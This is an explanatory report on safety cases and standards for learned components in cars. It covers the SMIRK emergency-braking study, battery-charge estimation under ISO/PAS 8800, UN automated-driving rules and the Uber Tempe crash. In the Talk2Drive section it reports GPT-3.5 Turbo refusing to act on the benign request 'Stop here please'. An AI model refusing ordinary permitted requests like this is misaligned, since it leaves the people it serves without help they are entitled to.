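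The safety case is complete only for the learned component. RISE, the Swedish research institute responsible for SMIRK, assumes that the development around that component complies with ISO 26262 and warns against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

### How SMIRK decides to brake

Borg and colleagues chose a very narrow operational design domain so they could finish a safety case for it. The car travels at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The pedestrian is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

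SMIRK reaches its decision in five steps:

1. The radar detects an object, and a program calculates the time to collision. If this is less than 4 seconds, the process continues.
2. A YOLOv5s network, from the same family as the runway detector, looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. If the network finds one, an OOD monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
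4. A set of simple rules checks plausibility, for example that the pedestrian is not flying.
5. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes with full force.

The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. This one compresses its input by about 97 per cent. It learned to reconstruct the training images, so its errors are usually larger on unfamiliar ones. SMIRK rejects a detection if the mean squared error exceeds 0.004, and a rejected object stays rejected whatever later images show.

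An alarm from the lidar layer in Perception Simplex makes the car brake, whereas an alarm from SMIRK's monitor stops automatic braking and leaves the driver to respond. SMIRK's monitor can prevent braking for a harmless object, but a false alarm prevents automatic braking for a real pedestrian.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The safety case follows AMLAS, a six-stage method described in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021). The stages involve 34 documents, data sets and other items, and each stage ends with a part of the safety argument in goal structuring notation.

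| Stage | What the developers do | In SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which vehicle safety requirements the learned component must help to meet | Brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| 2. Requirements | Turn these into measurable requirements for the component and review them | Six performance and four robustness requirements |
| 3. Data | Specify, produce and check the data | Simulated images of eight human figures and five shapes |
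| 4. Learning | Train the model and test it on separate data | 139,526 internal test images |
| 5. Verification | Test the model independently on data its developers have not seen | 208,884 images, tested by a different company |
| 6. Deployment | Integrate the model, test the whole system and plan for its errors | 76 simulated test drives |

Developers return to an earlier stage when a later one reveals a problem. AMLAS starts from the vehicle's safety requirements and assumes they are correct. The safety case for the whole vehicle has to justify that assumption.

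### From a hazard to a test result

In a workshop, Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. SMIRK might fail to detect a pedestrian, which is likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake without cause, which they call ghost braking. Ghost braking can be fatal too, and the driver has no chance to counteract it.

For the missed pedestrian, the chain from hazard to result is as follows:

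- Hazard: the car fails to brake for a pedestrian in its path.
- Vehicle requirement: SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
- Component requirement: the component identifies the pedestrian whenever the time to collision is less than 4 seconds.
- Measurable limit: the component misses pedestrians within 50 metres in at most 7 per cent of images.
- Test result: 3.2 per cent.

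The 4-second threshold comes from an earlier research system, and Borg and colleagues checked it against braking distances. At 70 km/h, a car covers about 78 metres in 4 seconds, which explains why several other requirements apply up to 80 metres.

A limit on the miss rate for single images does not determine how many people the car would hit. SMIRK must process at least 10 images a second, or about 40 in 4 seconds. A miss rate of 7 per cent could mean that the detector misses everyone in about 3 of those 40 images, which would barely delay the braking, or that it never sees 7 people in 100. A further requirement therefore states that, in 99 per cent of sequences of five consecutive images, the component must not miss the pedestrian more than once.

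### Simulated people and shapes

Hawkins and colleagues ask for data that are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Borg and colleagues turned these aims into 20 data requirements. One limits a labelled box to at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian.

Each human figure appears in 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances. The researchers divided the figures between the data sets:

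| Data set | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual clothes, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, boy, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

This division makes the verification test much harder than a random split would, because a random split would put the same figures in both training and testing. But the 208,884 verification images show only three people, so they provide good evidence about distances and angles but very little about the variety of human appearance. The simulator's catalogue also contained no girls or female road workers.

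### Results on the verification images

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, as a share of images within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, as a share of images within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

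SMIRK met its other two performance requirements. The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, against a limit of 50, and the slowest detection took 51.6 milliseconds, against a limit of 100.

Neither version of SMIRK meets all its requirements as written, although Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK does. The detector alone makes about twice the permitted number of false detections. Adding the monitor solves this, but then 2.3 per cent of sequences contain two or more misses, and the written requirement allows only 1 per cent. SMIRK passes because the test uses a limit of 3 per cent. An assessor would ask for a better result or a reason to accept the looser limit.

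Even a perfect detector would score only 96.3 per cent for correct detections, because about 3.7 per cent of the images within 80 metres show no pedestrian and can never count as correct. Of the images that do, the detector gets 99.9 per cent right on its own and 98.0 per cent with the monitor.

Some of the false detections are harmless, because a box counts as false if its intersection over union with the true box is below 0.5, even when it contains part of a real person. About half of the detector's 330 false detections within 80 metres were of the boy, for whom the car should brake anyway. The others were of pyramids, and the monitor rejected all of them.

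Within 80 metres, the monitor removed 307 false detections but added 2,762 missed pedestrians, about nine for every false detection removed. The ratio depends on the test set, in which 97 per cent of images show a person. Even so, the trade-off is hard to justify in this operating domain, which contains no other vehicles, because ghost braking is most dangerous when another vehicle is close behind.

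### The construction worker

The monitor's false alarms fall mainly on one person. Each figure in the table appears in about 69,300 images, at all distances:

| Figure | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Boy | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

SMIRK misses the boy mostly beyond 80 metres, where the requirements do not apply. The monitor's additional misses all occur within 50 metres. The construction worker appears in about a third of the images at that range, so SMIRK misses him in roughly 8 per cent of the images that show him. This is above the 7 per cent limit, even though the average is 3.2 per cent. It also suggests that SMIRK does not meet a separate requirement to identify pedestrians within 50 metres whatever their appearance.

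Borg and colleagues analysed the boy separately as the most difficult case and found a miss rate of only 0.81 per cent within 50 metres. He is the most difficult case for the detector alone, but when the detector and monitor work together, the construction worker is harder at close range.

The likely cause is that nobody in the training images wore work clothes. The monitor is supposed to reject unfamiliar objects such as pyramids, but it should still accept people in unfamiliar clothes. It added only 21 misses on the internal test images, so the developers had little warning of the problem. AMLAS requires separate verification data, and the independent test on that data revealed the problem.

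The consequences in operation could be worse than the image counts indicate. The number of sequences with repeated misses rose from 201 to 3,499, so many misses come close together. A rejected object also stays rejected, so a single false alarm would prevent SMIRK from braking for that person at all.

The system is also weaker at detecting people at the edge of the image. The detector found 84 per cent of those whose bounding box touched the edge, and the monitor reduced this to 78 per cent. A pedestrian who steps out from the side first appears in this position.

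### Test drives in the simulator

To test the whole system, Borg and colleagues varied the pedestrian's appearance, position, speed and direction, as well as the car's speed, which gave 2,430 combinations. They selected 25 that together include every pair of values, such as a child with a fast car. They added 13 scenarios with shapes instead of people, then repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10 per cent.

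SMIRK braked for the pedestrian in every run and never for a shape. If the 50 runs with pedestrians were independent random samples, this would support a failure rate below about 6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Only four of the 25 basic scenarios used the construction worker, too few to reveal occasional rejections.

The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 basic scenarios. These count as passes because the test only requires SMIRK to start braking. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and braking reduced the car's speed from 11 m/s to about 3 m/s. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 m/s and hit them at 15.99 m/s.

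In the second collision, immediate braking at 7.5 m/s², the rate in the Perception Simplex simulation, would have slowed the car to about 5 m/s before it reached the runner. SMIRK's braking can therefore have taken effect only just before the impact. The published delay is zero, but it is counted from the moment the radar software first reports a time to collision below 4 seconds. A late radar report or slow brakes would not appear in this figure, so the learned component may have worked perfectly without making the pedestrian any safer.

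### Measurement and judgement in the argument

The argument combines measured results with claims that depend on people's judgement:

| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| The component meets its numerical limits | Measurement on the verification images |
| The component is fast enough | Measurement during the test drives |
| The data cover the operating domain | Measured distributions of distance and position, and judgement about which variations matter |
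| The hazards and their ratings are right | Judgement in a workshop |
| The numerical limits are strict enough | Earlier publications, feasibility tests and expert review |
| The test environment represents the place of use | The simulator is also where SMIRK operates |

The limits are the weakest part of this argument. The figure of 93 per cent comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, which Hawkins and colleagues include only for clarification. Borg and colleagues report confirming it for SMIRK in a feasibility analysis and in system tests. Such tests can show that a detector with this accuracy usually triggers the brakes in the simulator, but not that the remaining risk is acceptable.

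Hawkins and colleagues want the vehicle requirements to state what risk is acceptable, for instance by comparison with an existing system. SMIRK's vehicle requirement does not state this, so an assessor cannot work out whether the component should detect 93 per cent of pedestrians or 99.99 per cent.

The verification was only partly independent. The Infotiv engineers who led it had no part in developing the model, but Infotiv belonged to the same project, and three of the paper's authors decided that SMIRK had passed two of the final tests. The industrial partners were also so worried about liability that the team removed most of the records of who contributed what. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens the validity of their work.

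### From the simulator to a road

AMLAS requires developers to demonstrate that a simulator represents the real operating environment, but its guidance does not develop the argument for this. SMIRK avoids the problem because it runs only in simulation. A manufacturer that reused the safety case for a real car would have to produce evidence from scratch that the simulator is representative.

The gap between simulation and reality would be large. Apart from moving clouds, the simulated scenery hardly changes, and nothing appears in it unless a script puts it there. The detector has therefore never had to distinguish a pedestrian from a road sign, a bush or a deer. All pedestrians share one radar signature and all shapes share another, so the radar results are also uncertain. In earlier work, members of the team found that very similar scenarios could give considerably different results in two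 simulators.

SMIRK's accuracy would probably fall as well. Feifel's detectors missed far more pedestrians in real photographs when trained only on synthetic images.

Borg and colleagues believe that the requirements would carry over to a real vehicle and that the data and deployment stages would change most. This is plausible for the structure of the requirements, but the numbers in them would need a new justification. Borg and colleagues also note that SMIRK operates alone, whereas a modern car combines many assistance systems, and that it is written in Python, which is not ideal for safety-critical software.

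The monitor would need changes too. When it examined the whole image, it showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog but could not pick out the shapes. It now switches off for objects closer than 10 metres, where its results are unreliable, and examines only the area around a detected pedestrian. If the detector misses a woman in dark clothes at night, the monitor therefore has nothing to check. Hawkins and colleagues describe a simple remedy in which a self-driving car measures the light level and returns control to the driver when it falls too low.

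### Recent work on safety cases and driverless trains

Researchers still use SMIRK as a reference. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites it alongside experiments in which language models draft safety cases, including one for Baidu's Apollo. A language model may save time on a document of this size, but someone must still compare each limit in the requirements with the limit in the tests.

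Railways face a similar problem but lack practical guidance for learned perception. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025) explains that driverless metros have spread on closed tracks, while open main lines remain difficult because the train must perceive what is ahead. Interviews with railway professionals suggest that methods from cars do not transfer directly. The paper applies part of SACRED, a method for assuring autonomous railway systems.

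Public test data for railways are also recent. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026) presents the first benchmark suite for railway perception. It tests how well systems detect tracks and objects, mark vegetation, track several objects at once, and estimate the train's own movement from a single camera. Such data could support the verification stage of a safety case. However, the limits would have to come from the railway's own hazards and braking distances, since SMIRK's 4 seconds would be far too short for a train at full speed.

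## Battery charge estimation: ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 used together

SMIRK's developers assumed that everything around their network complied with ISO 26262. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from another team at RISE, examines where that standard should stop and ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, should take over. Its example is a network that estimates how much charge an electric car's battery has left.

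The state of charge is the remaining charge as a percentage of the battery's capacity. Conventional estimators add up the current flowing in and out, compare the resting voltage with known values, or use a model of the battery's chemistry. The relation between these measurements and the charge changes with temperature, age and the rate of discharge. Learned estimators have become popular because they can model such complicated relations.

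An estimate that is too low can be dangerous because it can lead to overcharging. If the battery is 95 per cent full but the estimator reports 85 per cent, a charger that relied on this figure would keep charging the battery after it was full. Overcharging can overheat the battery, break down its electrolyte and, in extreme cases, start thermal runaway, in which the battery heats itself uncontrollably. The most severe hazard in the study is gas from the battery entering the passenger compartment.

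### Dividing the work

Skoglund and colleagues place a simple conventional monitor beside the network. It uses the battery's voltage and temperature to decide whether to block the network's estimate. As in the Simplex architecture, the strictest requirements can then go to the component that is easiest to verify. The two standards divide the system as follows:

| Part of the system | Standard |
|---|---|
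| The whole vehicle function | ISO 26262 |
| The monitor and other conventional components | ISO 26262 |
| Conventional code inside the AI system, such as a program that scales the voltage before the network receives it | ISO 26262 |
| The AI system as a whole | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| The trained network | ISO/PAS 8800 |

With this division, ISO/PAS 8800 is not applied to code that engineers can read. The monitor's developers can use the methods in Part 6 of ISO 26262, including inspection and branch coverage, without adapting them.

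### The requirements that reach the network

Skoglund and colleagues expect the monitor to stop only some dangerous failures, so the network needs safety requirements of its own. For example, the monitor may miss a moderate error in the estimate when the voltage and temperature are both normal.

To find out what remains, they treat the estimator as a sensor. Part 5 of ISO 26262 lists typical sensor failures: a value outside the valid range, a constant offset, a value that sticks at a plausible level, and oscillation. Skoglund and colleagues assigned each of the standard's countermeasures to either the monitor or the network, which left three concerns on the network's side:

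- During operation, the system must detect an estimate that sticks or oscillates.
- Before release, developers must run test patterns with known answers to find estimates that stick or have an offset.
- The system must detect sensor readings outside their valid range and respond safely.

ISO/PAS 8800 governs the work on these concerns. Two further concerns are whether the training data represent the conditions of use and whether they remain valid. A battery changes as it ages, so the manufacturer has to keep checking, while the battery is in use, that the assumptions made during training still hold.

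The requirements are still too general to test against, because Skoglund and colleagues give neither an ASIL for the estimator nor a maximum permitted error. An assessor would need to know how many percentage points below the true charge the estimate can be before charging becomes dangerous.

### Faults in single bits

The experiments concern the second of these requirements. Skoglund and colleagues used an existing recurrent network, which processes readings in order. Each estimate uses 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature, scaled to values between 0 and 1. The network was trained on data from six discharge cycles of one type of lithium-ion cell, and it performs well at 25°C.

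The computer stores each reading as 64 bits. In every run, the researchers fixed one bit of one input at 0 or 1 from the start of the discharge to imitate a permanent hardware fault. They tested bits 3 to 64 of all three inputs, which gives 372 combinations (62 bits × 3 inputs × 2 values). They left out the first two bits because a fault there could produce a number large enough to crash the program.

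The effect of a fault depends on how the bits encode a number. Bit 1 gives the sign, bits 2 to 12 give an exponent E, and the rest give a fraction F:

value = ± (1 + F) × 2^(E − 1023)

A change in the exponent therefore multiplies or divides the reading by a power of two. Some examples:

| True reading | Fault | Reading the network receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Bit 12 stuck at 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | Bit 11 stuck at 1 | 0.75 (the bit was already 1) |
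| 0.4 | Bit 11 stuck at 1 | 1.6 |
| 0.75 | Bit 11 stuck at 0 | 0.1875 |
| 0.75 | Bit 3 stuck at 0 | Practically 0 |

Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors in the estimate, followed by faults in the current and then the temperature. The effect also depended on how full the battery was. With bit 11 of the voltage stuck at 1, the estimate was significantly wrong only below about 44 per cent charge, where the scaled voltage had fallen below 0.5, so a test with a nearly full battery would have missed this fault.

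Bits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature readings more than the other inputs, but faults in the temperature readings affected the charge estimate least. The size of an input error therefore predicts its effect on the estimate poorly, and developers have to run the network to measure that effect.

A range check would catch some of these faults, such as readings of 1.5 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A reading of 0.1875 is within range, so the system would have to compare it with earlier readings or another sensor to reject it.

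The experiments show that the network is sensitive to such faults, but they are weak evidence about the risk of overcharging. Skoglund and colleagues measured the size of each error but not its direction, and only an estimate that is too low leads to overcharging. The data also include no charging, although the researchers consider the results illustrative of it. They did not test the monitor. If it reads the same voltage sensor as the network, a stuck bit could cause errors in both.

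### Why a battery is easier than a camera

Skoglund and colleagues consider ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 sufficient for a function without complex sensors such as cameras, radar or lidar. With such sensors, developers would need ISO 21448 as well.

Each battery estimate uses 900 numbers, while each image in the traffic-sign experiment had 2,304 pixels. The more important difference is that every battery reading is a voltage, a current or a temperature. Engineers can therefore state its valid range and how quickly it can change, and the grounding problem does not arise. The correct answer is also a single number that a laboratory can determine, so a requirement such as "never more than 5 percentage points too low" would be easy to test.

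A safe response is easier to find too, because a parked car can simply stop charging.

Success with a battery estimator would therefore be weak evidence that the same division of work is adequate for a camera. The estimator is more useful for testing whether the two standards can be used together at all.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

A learned estimator can be dangerous even without a malfunction. For example, a network that works well at 25°C might give poor estimates in winter. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers such weaknesses even in functions outside the scope of ISO 21448. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance.

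The specification extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 for their functional insufficiencies. It applies both to AI that performs a function and to AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so it would cover a learned monitor like SMIRK's. Its main additions are:

- An AI life cycle. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI system, prepare data, train and test the model, and repeat earlier steps if the evidence is inadequate. They can also change the surrounding system, for instance by restricting the operating conditions.
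- Safety properties, such as robustness, that developers use to turn a general requirement into specific ones.
- A life cycle for data sets, with its own safety analysis, requirements, verification and maintenance.
- Architectural measures, such as redundancy, and measures for the development process.
- An assurance argument, for which an annex gives an example structure. The argument may combine numerical targets with qualitative reasoning.
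- Monitoring in operation. The manufacturer collects field data, re-evaluates the argument periodically and approves a retrained model again before releasing it.

The AMLAS method used for SMIRK addresses many of the same topics as ISO/PAS 8800. ISO/PAS 8800 connects these topics to the automotive standards and includes an analysis of the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, gives guidance on AI in safety functions across all industries. It classifies applications by the task the AI performs and by how far existing standards can demonstrate that the technology is safe. Existing standards are enough to demonstrate safety for Class I. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts many of the report's ideas to cars but does not explicitly use its classes. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is planned as the report's successor and is intended to add requirements to the guidance.

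### The missing thresholds

ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify how accurate a network must be. According to ISO, applications differ too much and the technology changes too quickly to set detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. Developers therefore have to set their own limits and justify them in the assurance argument. The specification also does not cover the hazard analysis, which is part of the work on the whole vehicle.

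Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm give an example in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). A car lets the driver take both hands off the wheel, but only on motorways. If its perception software mistakes a road beside a motorway for the motorway, the car may offer hands-off driving on a road the system cannot handle.

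Under ISO 26262, this event is rated S2, E2 and C2, which sum to 6, so the function needs only ordinary quality management. ISO 21448 still requires developers to assess the remaining risk against an acceptance criterion, because severity and controllability are both above zero and low exposure does not remove the hazard from consideration. The criterion could be, for example, that the new system must be at least as safe as the one it replaces, or that its benefits must outweigh any new risks. Developers then turn the criterion into measurable targets for simulation and road tests.

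This is a good reason not to assume that "quality management only" means harmless. An emergency brake or a hands-off function can contain a learned component that has no ASIL but still needs a full analysis under ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800.

Abbaspour and colleagues go on to derive numerical requirements for the software that recognises the motorway. They present them as a proof of concept, and the numbers are their own:

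| Quantity | Example limit |
|---|---|
| Correct classifications | At least 99% |
| False classifications | At most 1 in 10 hours |
| Confidence below 0.80 | Alert the driver and slow down, starting within 100 ms |
| Undesired events, such as collisions | At most 1 in a million kilometres |

The first two limits are hard to reconcile. The software must update its confidence at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each update counts as a classification, 99 per cent accuracy allows 1,800 errors in that time, whereas the second limit allows one. The limits could be compatible if a long run of wrong answers counted as a single error, but the requirement would have to include that definition.

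A manufacturer also needs evidence of how often errors lead to accidents. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one in 1,000 kilometres. The last limit would then allow at most 1 in 1,000 of these errors to lead to an undesired event. Abbaspour and colleagues propose comparing test results with the risk target and tightening the requirements if necessary. This procedure is sound, but a manufacturer would still have to justify the target.

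### Language models that control a car

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover examine proposals to let language models turn a driver's spoken requests into driving commands. This use of AI fits ISO/PAS 8800 less well.

A carmaker usually buys such a model from an AI company and so cannot choose the training data, trace safety requirements to that data or make targeted changes during training. As a result, much of the specification's life cycle is outside the carmaker's control.

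Feakins and colleagues also criticise how ISO/PAS 8800 treats value alignment, which it defines as behaviour "aligned with human values and with the expected human intent of the system". It covers the topic in only a few short sections and suggests measures such as adversarial testing, an ethical framework and a specification of values. For a purchased model, specifying values may amount to writing instructions in its prompt, and nobody has shown that this is reliable enough for a safety function.

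The team looked for concrete failures by testing Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which a speech recogniser transcribes the driver's words and a language model selects a command for the car. They spoke 30 requests to each of four versions of the system and compared the selected commands with those of a simple keyword-matching program.

| Language model | Average time from speech to command | Longest time | Same command as the keyword program |
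|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s for the language model alone | 105.1 s | 19 of 30 |

At 70 km/h, a car travels about 36 metres in 1.8 seconds and 2 kilometres in 105 seconds. The last column does not measure correctness, because the keyword program also makes mistakes, such as responding to "Please speed up" with a lane change to the left.

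The individual failures are more informative. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help, while the three newer models and the keyword program selected stopping. In the test of Claude Opus 4.5, the recogniser returned empty text when asked to slow down and move to the right lane, and the system selected a left lane change. A conventional check could have rejected the empty input, just as the battery estimator's system should reject an impossible voltage.

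Feakins and colleagues present these results as proof that such failures can happen and do not estimate how often they do. Newer models have replaced all four. The timings also depend on the set-up, so the team goes too far in concluding that models which reason step by step are entirely unsuitable for cars. The criticism of the specification does not depend on these models. The specification contains little guidance on how a carmaker should assure a general-purpose model trained by another company.

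### Standards under revision

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026. By May, however, ISO had abandoned two preliminary projects linked to the revision, 8800-1 and 8800-2.

A planned technical report, ISO/AWI TR 25026, may help with the missing thresholds. Work on it began on 2 June 2026, according to *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026), a project record from DIN, the German standards institute. Technical reports provide information, not requirements, so this one might help developers choose a measure of accuracy but would not oblige them to reach a particular value.

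A third edition of ISO 26262 is also in preparation, but published timetables for it conflict. The clearest evidence is DIN's record for Part 7 (production, operation, service and decommissioning), which shows that ISO began revising the part on 21 October 2024 and that it was still a working draft without a publication date in June 2026. The 2018 edition remains current until the new one is published.

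### The UN rules on automated driving

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. On 24 June 2026, governments at the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted binding rules for automated driving systems, the first international framework for such systems (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*).

The framework has two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to the vehicle-rule tracking service GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries with other systems, including the United States. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country then starts its own process to adopt all or part of the text. A country that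 decides it cannot do so must give its reasons in writing.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the text on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The regulation will take effect after that period unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported in June that it would take about a month.

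An automated vehicle must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The summary of the rules in UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes them as relying less on fixed tests with pass marks than on three other elements:

- A safety case. Its evidence must combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads.
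- A safety management system, which is the set of processes the manufacturer uses to control risk throughout the vehicle's life. The rules require audits of these processes.
- Monitoring in service. The manufacturer must follow the system's performance on the road and report safety-related incidents and failures. The vehicle must record the relevant data.

These requirements apply to the whole driving system, whatever technology it uses. A manufacturer that relies on a learned pedestrian detector must therefore work out how well the detector has to perform for the car to match a careful driver, and support that figure with evidence. ISO/PAS 8800 provides a method for this, but neither the standard nor the comparison with a careful driver specifies the figure.

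Simulators must meet credibility criteria, so results like SMIRK's would not be enough on their own for a learned component. The management system would have to control the component's retraining. Monitoring could reveal a weakness that the test data missed, such as poor detection at night, but possibly only after someone has been hurt.

The quality of the result will depend heavily on the people who examine the safety case. A safety case can cover far more situations than a fixed test, which developers can tune a network to pass. But a fixed test is the same for every manufacturer, while two authorities might reach different conclusions from the same evidence in a safety case. The guidance document is meant to reduce such differences by explaining how to interpret each requirement.

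GlobalAutoRegs lists a request for a second phase of work on both texts, with final draft amendments due by January 2029. A separate UN working group on AI is writing a reference document. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the document's planned topics include monitoring, assurance arguments and the treatment of data as a safety-relevant product of engineering.

The framework does not cover systems that only assist a driver, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* points out, so an emergency brake like SMIRK falls outside it. The UN has separate rules for emergency braking. The working group responsible for them met in Tokyo in November 2026 and agreed that tests with pedestrians at night are a priority. Under its timetable, the amended rules would enter into force in September 2028, with transitional periods until 2030 or 2031.

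## Failures on public roads: Tempe in 2018 and stopped school buses

The UN rules will require manufacturers to monitor automated vehicles in service and report failures. Two American cases already have detailed official records. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In 2025 and 2026, driverless Waymo cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children. Neither case was mainly a failure of detection. Uber's system detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the car hit her, and the defect Waymo reported made cars drive on after they had slowed or stopped for a bus.

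### Tempe, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a street-lit road, away from any crosswalk. A modified Volvo XC90 approached at about 71 km/h, controlled by an experimental driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. One operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the system's own data:

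| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
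| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency but withholds braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the system ignored the earlier positions. Suppose a person is 4.0, 5.4 and 6.8 metres from the kerb at one-second intervals. These positions give a walking speed of 1.4 m/s across the road. If the class changed at the third position, the system would use only that position, which gives no speed, and would treat the person as stationary.

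The system also did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only while it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

When the system detected the emergency, it withheld braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay because a false alarm could make the car brake violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. By then hard braking could not prevent it, and the car hit the woman at about 63 km/h.

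The delay probably mattered less than the 4.4 seconds of wrong predictions before it. The system limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up by only 5 m/s² per second. With these limits, a rough calculation gives an impact speed of about 56 km/h even without the delay. With the build-up of 20 m/s² per second that Uber later allowed, the speed would have been about 37 km/h.

### The operator and the company

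The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, including most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. It describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails.

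Uber had made this more likely. In autumn 2017, it reduced the crew from two operators to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The checks they did make over about ten months found 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber's self-driving division also had no safety plan or dedicated safety manager.

A safety case for these tests would have had to name the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency and provide evidence that operators stayed attentive. SMIRK's hazard rating depends on a similar assumption, that the driver can still brake.

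### What might have prevented the crash

The best evidence supports an independent braking channel. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but it was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated its system's response to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system avoided hitting her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Slowing the car slightly was often enough, because it gave her time to walk clear.

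Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at about the highest speed at which the system could handle pedestrians. However, when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the situation on a closed track with a dummy, the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

The lidar layer in Perception Simplex might also have braked, but its guarantee does not extend to a woman walking into the car's lane.

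The argument for a consistency monitor is an inference from the crash log. A real object does not change from a vehicle to a bicycle and back, so a rule that compared classifications over time could have flagged the contradiction about four seconds before impact. One crash log is not enough to establish how often the same changes occurred in ordinary traffic. If they were common, the monitor would have caused many false alarms, the problem that led Uber to delay braking.

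A rule about body parts would probably have helped less, because the woman becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 38 metres away. Braking at 7 m/s², the car would have needed about 28 metres to stop, so an alarm from the camera could have prevented the collision only if the car had braked hard almost immediately.

Better requirements would have addressed the fault earliest. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks and that their training covered this. Uber therefore knew about the hazard but had not written a requirement for path prediction to handle it. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so under ISO 21448 the fault was a functional insufficiency.

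After the crash, Uber changed its software to consider that any pedestrian might cross the road, keep an object's history when its class changed, and brake without the earlier delay. In Uber's simulation, the newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. The simulation tested the new version as a whole, so it does not show how much each change contributed.

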